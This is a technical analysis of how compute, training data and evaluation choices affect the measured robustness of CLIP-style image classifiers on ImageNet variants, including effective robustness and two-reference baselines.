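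Accuracy rose by more points on all five variants than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, however, error fell by a smaller share than on ImageNet. Their accuracy gap with ImageNet narrowed by just over a point, only because they had more error to begin with. A ViT-H/14 makes 1.52 mistakes on ImageNet-Sketch for every mistake on ImageNet, compared with 1.38 for a ViT-B/32.

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet account for 89% of the narrowing of the average gap, and ImageNet-A alone for 63%. Average error on the four variants other than ImageNet-A fell by 36%, only slightly more than the 34% drop on ImageNet.

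The gap on ImageNet-R is negative, most likely because ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes as ImageNet. This lowers the average gap. Over the other four variants, the mean gap is 19.9 points for ViT-B/32 and 11.4 for ViT-H/14, compared with 14.0 and 6.8 over all five in the first table.

The advantage in points doesn't hold at every step of the series either. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, accuracy rose 2.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.8 on ImageNet. From ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14, it rose 1.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet, even though error fell by a larger share on ImageNet-R. ViT-L/14 had only 12.6% error on ImageNet-R, so a large relative reduction amounted to few points.

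### Class lists and unavoidable errors

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the two variants that lag in relative terms, are the only two with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The three with fewer classes are all ahead. This may be a coincidence, since the tests differ in many other ways, but having fewer classes could be part of the reason. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A leave out many pairs of similar classes. If more compute reduces confusion between very different classes faster than confusion between similar ones, error would fall faster on a test with fewer classes, whether or not its images were unusual.

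Checking this would require ImageNet scores for only the classes in each variant, which Cherti and colleagues do not report. For example, the exponent could be higher than 0.13 on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

ImageNet-V2 needs no such correction. Accuracy on it rose 1.10 points for each point gained on ImageNet, the same rate that Recht and colleagues found in 2019 among classifiers trained on ImageNet. The ratio is similar when the improvement comes from better data. Nezhurina and colleagues list two models with the same ViT-L/14 design, one trained on LAION-2B and the other on DataComp-1.4B. The DataComp model processed fewer than half as many samples during training, but it is 3.95 points better on ImageNet and 4.33 points better on ImageNet-V2, a ratio of 1.10. The rate of 1.1 therefore looks like a property of the two tests rather than an effect of compute.

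Wrong and ambiguous labels could also explain why relative progress is slower on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. They cause errors that no model can avoid, so total error falls by a smaller percentage than avoidable error does. If ImageNet had no unavoidable error, rates of about 5% on ImageNet-V2 and 9% on ImageNet-Sketch would mean that avoidable error fell by the same 34% on all three tests.

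ImageNet surely has some unavoidable errors too. If its floor is the 11.1% that Nezhurina and colleagues fitted for CLIP on DataComp-1.4B, the floors would have to be about 17% on ImageNet-V2 and 21% on ImageNet-Sketch to explain the whole lag. The lowest errors among the zero-shot models compared earlier are about 19% and 22%, so these models would already have removed nearly all the avoidable errors, which seems unlikely. Fitted floors are very uncertain, though, so unavoidable errors may still explain part of the lag.

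### The logit scale

Researchers who plot accuracy on one test against accuracy on another usually stretch the axes. The logit scale spreads out values near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to gain, and the probit scale does much the same using the bell curve. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that a straight line fits ImageNet-V2 accuracy with an R² of 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0 on either stretched scale, and that stretching the axes matters most when models span a wide range of accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found almost the same fit on ImageNet with both scales, 0.996 for logit and 0.995 for probit. For ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, switching from logit to probit raises the slope for average accuracy on the variants from 1.38 to 1.43.

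Switching from ordinary axes to stretched ones, such as probit or logit, can reverse the conclusion about whether robustness keeps pace with accuracy. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with scores on four new test sets. On ordinary axes, the slopes were 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, so an improvement on SQuAD came with a larger improvement on three of the four new sets. On probit axes, the slopes were 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, all below 1. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch show the same reversal here, with slopes of 1.10 and 1.12 on ordinary axes and 0.96 and 0.93 on logit axes.

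Stretched probit axes are practical because the data fit a straight line better on them, but that doesn't make a slope of 1 on those axes the true definition of keeping pace. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) argues that the good fit may be a coincidence, because trends that only look straight on probit axes can arise under quite general conditions.

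The slope also depends on the order of averaging. The logit slope of the average accuracy is 1.38, but the average of the five separate logit slopes is 1.51. The two differ because the logit function is nonlinear, and the gap is large enough to matter when comparing studies that average in different orders.

### How the choice of models changes the exponents

The two-point exponents are 0.129 for ImageNet and 0.153 for the average over the variants. Both are higher than the published 0.11 and 0.13, mainly because the starting point, a ViT-B/32, is well below the compute frontier.

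The next table keeps ViT-H/14 as the end point and changes only the starting model. All the models trained on LAION-2B.

| Starting model | Increase in compute | ImageNet exponent (p) | Variant exponent (q) | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 34 billion samples | 26 times | 0.129 | 0.153 | 1.18 |
| ViT-L/14, 3 billion samples | 25 times | 0.107 | 0.120 | 1.12 |
| ViT-B/32, 3 billion samples | 290 times | 0.116 | 0.122 | 1.04 |
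| ViT-L/14, 34 billion samples | 2.2 times | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.99 |

Starting from the ViT-L/14 with short training nearly reproduces the published exponents. Over the widest range of compute, ImageNet error fell by 48% and average error on the variants by 50%. In the last step, from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14, both fell by about 11%. This shows that the variants' advantage is not consistent across the series, but it can't show that the advantage has ended, because the step is small enough for random variation between training runs to matter.

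*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports a similar problem with small image classifiers tested on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. A single fit over all sizes of a simple network gave an exponent of 0.156 for error against model size, but the exponent between neighbouring sizes fell from 0.23 for the smallest networks towards 0.10 for the largest. Comparing exponents fitted to different ranges of model size can therefore be misleading.

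The ratio of average error on the variants to ImageNet error is a simpler check because it needs no compute estimate. Across all eleven LAION-2B models, this ratio stays between 1.30 and 1.42, while ImageNet error ranges from 22% to 43%. The ViT-B/32 trained on 34 billion samples has the highest ratio, so the usual comparison of that model with ViT-H/14 makes scale look most beneficial to robustness.

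For ViT-B/32, longer training raised the ratio of variant error to ImageNet error from 1.35 at 3 billion samples to 1.42 at 34 billion. Accuracy rose by 10.1 points on the variants and 9.1 on ImageNet, but ImageNet error fell by a larger proportion. For ViT-L/14, the ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.31. More compute can therefore raise or lower relative robustness, and the effect may depend on whether the compute goes into a larger model or longer training.

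### Do similar exponents mean matching gains in robustness?

Cherti and colleagues call the exponents of 0.11 and 0.13 similar, and take this as a sign that better accuracy brings a corresponding improvement on the robustness tests. This is a fair description of the relative fall in error for models trained on LAION, averaged over the variants, but it fits the individual variants poorly because their exponents range from 0.10 to 0.24.

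It also doesn't extend to OpenAI's models, whose exponents of 0.16 and 0.24 give a q/p of about 1.5. LAION models of the same three sizes, also trained for 13 billion samples, have a q/p of 1.11, calculated from the smallest and largest of the three. Rounding in the exponents could put OpenAI's q/p anywhere from about 1.4 to 1.6, still well above 1.11.

Small differences between exponents are also a poor basis for forecasts. If q is larger than p, the two power laws must eventually cross, and beyond that point average error would be lower on the variants than on ImageNet. With Cherti and colleagues' published formulas, the crossing falls at about 100 times the compute of ViT-H/14. With the two-point exponents, it falls at about 80,000 times when they are calculated from ViT-B/32, and at about a billion times when they are calculated from the ViT-L/14 with short training. Curves with a floor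 might never cross. Nezhurina and colleagues do not give the coefficients of their fits for the variants, so we can't tell from their study how the exponents compare once floors are included.

The match between the exponents also depends on testing the models zero-shot. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned some of their image encoders on ImageNet's labelled pictures and then tested them on four of the variants. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, error fell by 29% on ImageNet, 28% on ImageNet-V2, 36% on ImageNet-Sketch, 55% on ImageNet-A and 59% on ImageNet-R. Error therefore fell more on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, whereas in the zero-shot comparison it fell less.

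Much of this happened because the extra training hurt the small model more. ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet-R dropped from 76.5% to 59.2%, while ViT-H/14's dropped from 89.3% to 83.3%. Size may not be the only cause, since the peak learning rate was 20 times higher for ViT-B/32. Still, how well robustness gains keep pace with ImageNet accuracy between these two encoders depends heavily on what happens after the original training.

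Changes in training method can raise accuracy much more on the variants than on ImageNet, without extra compute. Bolya and colleagues changed the training of a ViT-L/14 one step at a time, keeping the compute budget and data fixed. Five of the changes, including larger batches, a different optimiser and a final stage with larger images, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 points on a six-test average. That average includes ImageNet, so the gain on the five variants alone was about 5.6 points, or 2.7 points for each point gained on ImageNet.

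The accuracy gap between ImageNet and the variants can't explain a ratio that high. If errors fell by the same proportion on both, the model would need to make 2.7 times as many errors on the variants as on ImageNet to produce it, and the LAION-2B models make at most 1.42 times as many. Bolya and colleagues infer that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training methods can raise robustness. Their results support the claim about training methods, but the experiment doesn't test the claim about data because the data stayed the same throughout.

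In another of their experiments, brief training on videos paired with titles and descriptions raised a model's accuracy on ObjectNet from 85.8% to 87.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 83.3% to 83.2%.

None of the four measures separates a gain in robustness from the gain in accuracy on the variants that any model with higher ImageNet accuracy would show. An exponent of 0.13 there could come entirely from models getting better at recognising objects in general. Cherti and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to derive scaling laws that control for the higher accuracy of larger models.

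## Effective robustness and the choice of reference accuracy

Effective robustness is the part of a model's accuracy on a variant that its ImageNet accuracy does not predict. Taori and colleagues defined it in 2020 as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{ood}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{id}(f))$$

Here acc_id is the accuracy of model f on the reference test and acc_ood is its accuracy on the shifted test. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with reference accuracy x. To find it, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks trained on ImageNet's standard training set with no special technique for robustness, and fitted a straight line to their accuracies on the logit scale:

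$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it has a positive value.

Two published results give approximate coefficients for ImageNet-V2. For an EfficientNet-L2 with 88.3% on ImageNet, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, to 79.7%. For a ResNet-152 with 78.3% on ImageNet, Recht and colleagues measured 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. Subtracting the network's effective robustness of 0.27 points gives the line's prediction of 66.7%. The line through these two points has w = 0.91 and b = −0.47.

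OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 scores 78.0% on ImageNet, which is 1.264 on the logit scale. Multiplying by 0.91 and subtracting 0.47 gives 0.680, which converts back to a predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 66.4%. The model actually scores 70.8%, so its effective robustness is 4.4 percentage points.

A model can have high effective robustness and still have low accuracy on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a given network. On a test that scores each network on its worst frame in short video clips, networks trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line only because their accuracy on the reference frames had fallen even further.

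### The 2020 testbed

On ImageNet-V2, nearly all of the 204 networks that Taori and colleagues tested were within about two points of the line. Among networks at least as accurate as a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above, and the EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, was 1.1 points above. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

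Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of the ImageNet training set, from a half to a thirty-second of its size. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the line, as did networks trained on fewer classes. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both test sets but did not increase effective robustness.

Effective robustness can be far larger on other variants. On ImageNet-R, it reached 29.1 points for a network trained on extra data and 11.2 points for one trained on ImageNet images distorted with DeepAugment and AugMix. An average over several variants therefore depends mostly on the variants where ordinary networks do worst.

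### When accuracies fall on a line

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models follow a line. *Accuracy on the Line* tested this in 2021 with more than 3,000 trained models. One comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version. Neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all fell on the same line. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line (R² = 0.99).

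The study offers a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier separates them along some direction θ of length 1. On the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the cumulative bell curve Φ, its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. Now let a distribution shift multiply the centre by a, move it a distance s in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by g. The new accuracy is

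$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ood}) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{id}) + \frac{s}{g\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. The last term is then close to zero, so every classifier falls on a line with slope a/g.

By the same equation, a model can score higher than the line predicts if its training data contain information about Δ, because training can then produce a θ that points partly along Δ. Real images do not form two round clusters, but this is a plausible explanation of how a model trained on web images that include many drawings could score above the line.

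The line fails on some shifts:

- **Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17).** Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.
- **CIFAR-10 with random noise added.** The fit had an R² of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, which agrees with the theory, since the theory requires the shift to rescale the existing spread.
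- **Wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam).** Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.88) and networks trained from scratch followed another, much more loosely (R² = 0.54). With a different split of the data, the trend was less regular still.

In such cases β(x) is a poor prediction for any particular model, so a model's distance from it is a weak measure of robustness. ImageNet-V2 doesn't have this problem, but ImageNet-A does because of its bend, and Taori and colleagues had to fit its line in two pieces.

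*Accuracy on the Line* also tested classifiers that had not been trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks applied directly to CIFAR-10's ten classes followed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they returned to the ordinary line. The two CLIP models tested were slightly above the ordinary line when used zero-shot.

### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy

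If two models have the same reference accuracy, no fitted line is needed to compare them. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, makes such a comparison between a large zero-shot CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet:

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
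| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The ImageNet-V2 line recovered above predicts 64.3% for a network with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, which matches the ResNet-101's score. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is therefore 5.8 points, more than twice the best value among the accurate networks in the 2020 testbed.

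The ImageNet-A result exaggerates the difference, because that set consists of images that a model closely related to the ResNet-101 misclassified. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average lead falls from 41 points to 33, which is still very large.

The share of the accuracy gap that CLIP closed depends on how the gap is calculated. Subtracting the average accuracy on the five variants from 76.2% gives a gap of 43.7 points for the ResNet-101 and 2.5 for CLIP, a reduction of 94%. This overstates the reduction because the class lists do not match. Radford and colleagues report a reduction of up to 75%, using matched classes and including two further tests made from video frames. On the two variants that use all 1,000 classes, CLIP closed 49% of the gap for ImageNet-V2 and 69% for ImageNet-Sketch.

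### What happens after training on ImageNet

CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2 almost disappears when the model is adapted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled pictures to train a classifier on CLIP's image vectors. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-V2, but an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score 75.7% on ImageNet-V2. Adaptation raised CLIP's accuracy on both tests but reduced its effective robustness from 5.8 points to 0.2.

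Accuracy fell on the other four variants, least on ImageNet-A (1.9 percentage points) and most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points). The sketches lost 2.8 points and ObjectNet lost 3.8. Classifiers trained on a few labelled images per class had intermediate effective robustness.

The fine-tuning by Cherti and colleagues went further and changed all the weights of the image encoder. These are the results for the ViT-L/14 trained on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B:

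| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2% | 87.3% | +12.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.7% | 78.4% | +10.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 53.9% | 59.9% | +6.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.3% | 64.8% | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.4% | 81.7% | −5.7 |

Only ImageNet-R accuracy fell here. On ImageNet-V2, the fine-tuned model is 0.1 points above the baseline, compared with 4.5 before fine-tuning. The same calculation gives −0.8 points for the fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and 0.6 for the fine-tuned ViT-H/14. All three are about as robust on this test as networks trained only on ImageNet.

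"Loss of robustness" can therefore mean two different things. After fine-tuning, the ViT-L/14 makes about 45% more mistakes on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2 it makes a third fewer mistakes, and it has lost robustness only in the sense that its accuracy improved less there than on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for pictures like those in ImageNet-V2.

WiSE-FT avoids much of the loss from fine-tuning by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues tested it on small CLIP models trained on LAION, weighting the two versions equally. With ImageNet as the only reference, average effective robustness over four variants was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 points with WiSE-FT.

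### Does effective robustness grow with compute?

More compute can raise a model's accuracy on a variant in two ways. It can move the model along a line, so that ImageNet and variant accuracy rise together in the usual proportion, or it can move the model further above the baseline. Only the second counts as a gain in effective robustness.

Zero-shot models of different sizes often fall on their own line. If that line has slope s on the logit scale and the baseline has slope w, the vertical distance between them grows by s − w for each one-logit increase in ImageNet accuracy. For the LAION-2B models on ImageNet-V2, s is 0.96 and w is 0.91, so the lines are almost parallel. The next table gives the distance in both units.

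| Model | Relative compute | Expected on ImageNet-V2 | Measured | Effective robustness | Distance in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 4.3 points | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.8 | 57.7% | 62.3% | 4.6 points | 0.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12 | 63.2% | 67.7% | 4.5 points | 0.20 |
| ViT-g/14 | 15 | 64.8% | 69.6% | 4.8 points | 0.22 |
| ViT-H/14 | 26 | 66.4% | 70.8% | 4.4 points | 0.21 |

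Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not grow over a 26-fold increase in compute. ViT-H/14 is 12.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than ViT-B/32, but its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for almost all of that difference. Perception Encoder G, a far more accurate model from 2025, also has an effective robustness of 4.5 points.

The distance in logits does rise slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, and reaches 0.26 for Perception Encoder G. The two units disagree because a fixed distance in logits is worth fewer points near the top of the scale. For a small distance δ,

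$$\rho \approx \delta\,\beta(1-\beta)$$

The product β(1−β) is largest when the expected accuracy β is 50% and shrinks towards zero as β approaches 100%. A model 0.2 logits above the baseline has an effective robustness of 5.0 points if the expected accuracy is 50%, 3.0 points if it is 80%, and 0.9 points if it is 95%. Effective robustness ρ also cannot exceed 1 − β. Very accurate models can therefore make modest progress in logits while their effective robustness in points stays constant, and a fall in points is not by itself evidence that models have become less robust.

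ImageNet-Sketch shows the opposite pattern. Relative to a rough baseline through two ImageNet-trained networks, AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet and 12.0% on the sketches) and the ResNet-101 above, ViT-B/32 is about 36 points higher than expected and ViT-H/14 about 39. In logits, both are about 1.7 above the baseline. The gap in points grows because the expected accuracy rises from 17% to 27%, where the same distance in logits corresponds to more percentage points. Two networks make a weak baseline, but the result agrees with ImageNet-V2 in showing little or no growth relative to the baseline.

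Effective robustness on ImageNet-A grew from about 25 points for ViT-B/32 to about 53 for ViT-H/14, because ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy as either model misclassify nearly all ImageNet-A images. But ViT-H/14's ImageNet accuracy is just past the point where ordinary networks start to improve quickly on ImageNet-A, so the effective robustness of more accurate zero-shot models is bound to shrink.

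Calculating effective robustness properly on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet would require ImageNet scores on matched classes. The LAION-2B models have steep logit slopes on these two sets, so their effective robustness may well grow there.

### Two models that cannot share a line

Pairs of models from Cherti and colleagues' study show that ImageNet accuracy does not fix the average over the variants, even among models trained with the same code on data from the same source:

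| Model | Training set | Samples seen | ImageNet | Average over the variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-80M | 34 billion | 64.8% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-80M | 34 billion | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 3 billion | 62.7% | 47.8% |

The ViT-L/14 is 1.6 points worse than the ViT-B/32 on ImageNet but 1.7 points better on the variants, so no rising line can pass through both. If the ViT-L/14 followed the line from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 in the LAION-2B series, it would average about 50.0% on the variants. Its actual average is some 4 points higher, so it is more robust than expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

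The ViT-L/14 divides images into smaller patches, which helps on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet and could explain the reversal in the first pair. The two ViT-B/16 models show the same reversal even though they share an architecture, so patch size cannot explain theirs.

In both pairs, the model with the higher average on the variants used 11 to 12 times as much compute, which fits the idea that compute raises effective robustness. But that model was also trained on a much smaller dataset, repeated hundreds of times, so a shortage of unique data may have limited ImageNet accuracy more than accuracy on the variants. Separating the two explanations would require the LAION-80M models' scores on each variant, but the study reports only their average.

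### The case for a second reference test

All the results so far use ImageNet accuracy as the reference, whether or not the model trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues object that this favours zero-shot models. The reference test matches the training distribution of an ImageNet network but not that of a web-trained model, so the web-trained model's ImageNet score understates its general ability. The baseline then predicts too low an accuracy for it on the variants, and the gap between its actual and predicted accuracy looks like robustness.

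Their remedy is to add a reference test for the other training set. With x as accuracy on ImageNet and y as accuracy on held-out LAION pictures, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x,y)}{1-\beta(x,y)} = w_x\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + w_y\ln\frac{y}{1-y} + b$$

LAION has captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues had to build the second test. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept a picture only if its caption matched exactly one class. They then set aside 50 pictures from each class with at least 100 remaining, which gave 20,400 pictures in 408 classes.

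They then fitted the plane to 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Training on different fractions of the data produced a wide range of accuracies. They used four of the five variants, leaving out ImageNet-A because of its filtering, and compared only classes that appear in all the tests used.

The second reference made the predictions much better, above all for artwork:

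| Variant | R², ImageNet only | R², both references | Mean error, ImageNet only | Mean error, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.9 points | 2.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |

The advantage of the LAION models disappeared. The next table shows effective robustness in points, with ImageNet as the only reference ("one") or with the LAION test as a second reference ("two"). The last two columns are for larger OpenCLIP models, ViT-B/32s trained on LAION-400M, which Shi and colleagues did not use to fit the baselines.

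| Variant | ImageNet models, one | ImageNet models, two | LAION models, one | LAION models, two | OpenCLIP, one | OpenCLIP, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 | 0.05 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | 1.14 | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |
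| Average | −5.05 | −0.02 | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The baseline here differs from the one Taori and colleagues used because it is fitted to all 107 models. With one reference, it therefore lies between the two groups, and the ImageNet models have effective robustness well below zero. The difference between the groups is 11 points, not 5.96, and adding the second reference removes nearly all of it. The LAION models then average zero partly because the 1.77 points left on ObjectNet offset small negative values elsewhere.

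With one reference accuracy, the OpenCLIP models have almost four times the effective robustness of the small LAION models, but with two, the difference is only 1.3 points. The choice of reference can therefore determine whether effective robustness appears to grow with scale. This comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because the OpenCLIP models also differ in architecture and were trained on about 27 times as much data.

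### How far the two-reference result reaches

The plane may remove the difference between the groups almost automatically. A model trained on LAION will score higher on the LAION test than models with the same ImageNet accuracy that were trained on other data, so the two scores together are nearly enough to identify a model's training data. The coefficient fitted to the LAION score can then absorb any difference between the groups, whatever its cause.

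To check the plane, Shi and colleagues refitted it without the models trained on mixed data, then used it to predict those models' accuracy on the variants. The mean error was 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. The plane therefore does more than separate the two groups, since it also describes models between them reasonably well. The method also worked on tests with no artwork. On CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet networks appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, and 0.6 when the researchers added ImageNet accuracy.

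The result is less certain for large models. The LAION models used to fit the plane are ResNet-50s and ResNet-101s trained on at most 15 million pairs, less than 1% of LAION-2B. Most of the OpenCLIP models' scores are close to the plane's predictions, but their ImageNet-R scores are 7.5 points higher than predicted. Either some effective robustness remains on ImageNet-R, or the plane is inaccurate for models so much stronger than the ones used to fit it.

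The method also requires a held-out sample of every model's training data. WIT-400M is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the method to repeat the comparison with the ResNet-101. Recent encoders trained on private collections have the same problem. Weight-averaged models are another difficulty because their training distribution is unclear. Models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT after training on LAION still had 4.7 points of effective robustness with two references, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this.

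The most serious objection is to Shi and colleagues' assumption that the pictures in the LAION test resemble ordinary photographs more than they resemble the variants. They selected the pictures by caption alone, and a web picture captioned with the name of an animal may be a drawing or a toy. If the test contains many of these, accuracy on it is partly accuracy on artwork, and controlling for it removes the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to measure. The second reference improved the fit most on those two variants, which is some evidence for this objection. When Shi and colleagues replaced LAION with YFCC, whose pictures come from Flickr, the single-reference fit on ImageNet-R was already good (R² = 0.879), and the second reference raised it only to 0.965.

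The two versions of effective robustness are therefore best suited to different questions. Someone choosing between two models with equal ImageNet accuracy to classify sketches needs the version with one reference, by which the web-trained model is much better. The version with two references tests whether web training generalises beyond its own data better than ImageNet training does, and it shows no such advantage for small models.

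The ranking of models trained on the same data can depend on which version is used. Shi and colleagues ranked the 14 LAION models by effective robustness twice, first with the LAION test as the only reference and then with ImageNet added. The two rankings mostly agreed on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.65 on each. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch the correlations were −0.49 and −0.27, so models that looked more robust with one reference tended to look less robust with two.

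## How training data, architecture and loss change the curve

As compute grows, OpenAI's CLIP models improve faster on the ImageNet variants than LAION-trained models with the same architectures, with exponents of 0.24 and 0.13 respectively. Something besides compute must therefore affect the exponent, and the main candidates are the training data, the architecture and the loss.

Training data, architecture and loss could each change a scaling curve in two ways. In the power law E = βC^−α, where E is error and C is compute, a smaller β lowers the curve and reduces error by the same percentage at every level of compute. A larger α makes the curve steeper, so the benefit grows with compute. Lowering the curve has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. With α = 0.13, a 10% reduction in error is equivalent to a little over twice the compute, for small and large models alike.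 A comparison at a single model size can't show whether the curve is lower or steeper.

### OpenAI's data and LAION's

The fairest comparison is between models trained on WIT-400M and LAION-400M for about 13 billion samples. The two sets are about the same size, so both groups of models went through their data roughly 32 times. Cherti and colleagues list these ImageNet accuracies, along with a control experiment on batch size:

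| Model | WIT-400M | LAION-400M | OpenAI's lead | Gain from larger batches on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.1% | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 72.8% | 2.8 points | 0.2 points |

OpenAI's lead is almost nothing for the smallest model and grows with size, so its curve is steeper and not just lower.

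Batch size is the main known difference between the training recipes. OpenAI used about 32,000 pairs per batch, while many of the LAION runs used about 86,000. The larger batches raised the smallest model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points more than the largest model's, which would flatten the LAION trend slightly. But OpenAI's lead grew by 2.4 points, so batch size explains little of that growth. The batch-size comparison measured only ImageNet accuracy, so batch size could still affect accuracy on the variants.

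Image retrieval, in which a model finds the picture that matches a caption, gives better evidence that the data are responsible. LAION-trained models have steeper curves than OpenAI's on this task, with exponents of 0.08 against 0.05 on MS-COCO and 0.19 against 0.10 on Flickr30K. If OpenAI had just trained its models better, they should have had the advantage in both classification and retrieval. Cherti and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's way of collecting WIT-400M brought it closer to ImageNet. LAION's makers kept pairs that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored as good matches, which may suit retrieval better. OpenAI's older convolutional networks, also trained on WIT-400M, show the same pattern on ImageNet and MS-COCO, so the transformer architecture isn't the cause.

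The difference also remains after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled images, which removes any effect of prompts and class names. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, OpenAI's fine-tuned models gained 49 points on ImageNet-A, 26 on ImageNet-R and 18 on ImageNet-Sketch, while the LAION-2B models gained 37, 23 and 16. The steeper slope therefore seems to come from what the image encoders learned.

Testing the explanation directly would mean training more models on WIT-400M, changing its size, or removing the pictures most like ImageNet. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this because the dataset is private. Cherti and colleagues propose testing the explanation indirectly by building open datasets in different ways and seeing how the slopes change.

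### Language, prompts and the contrastive loss

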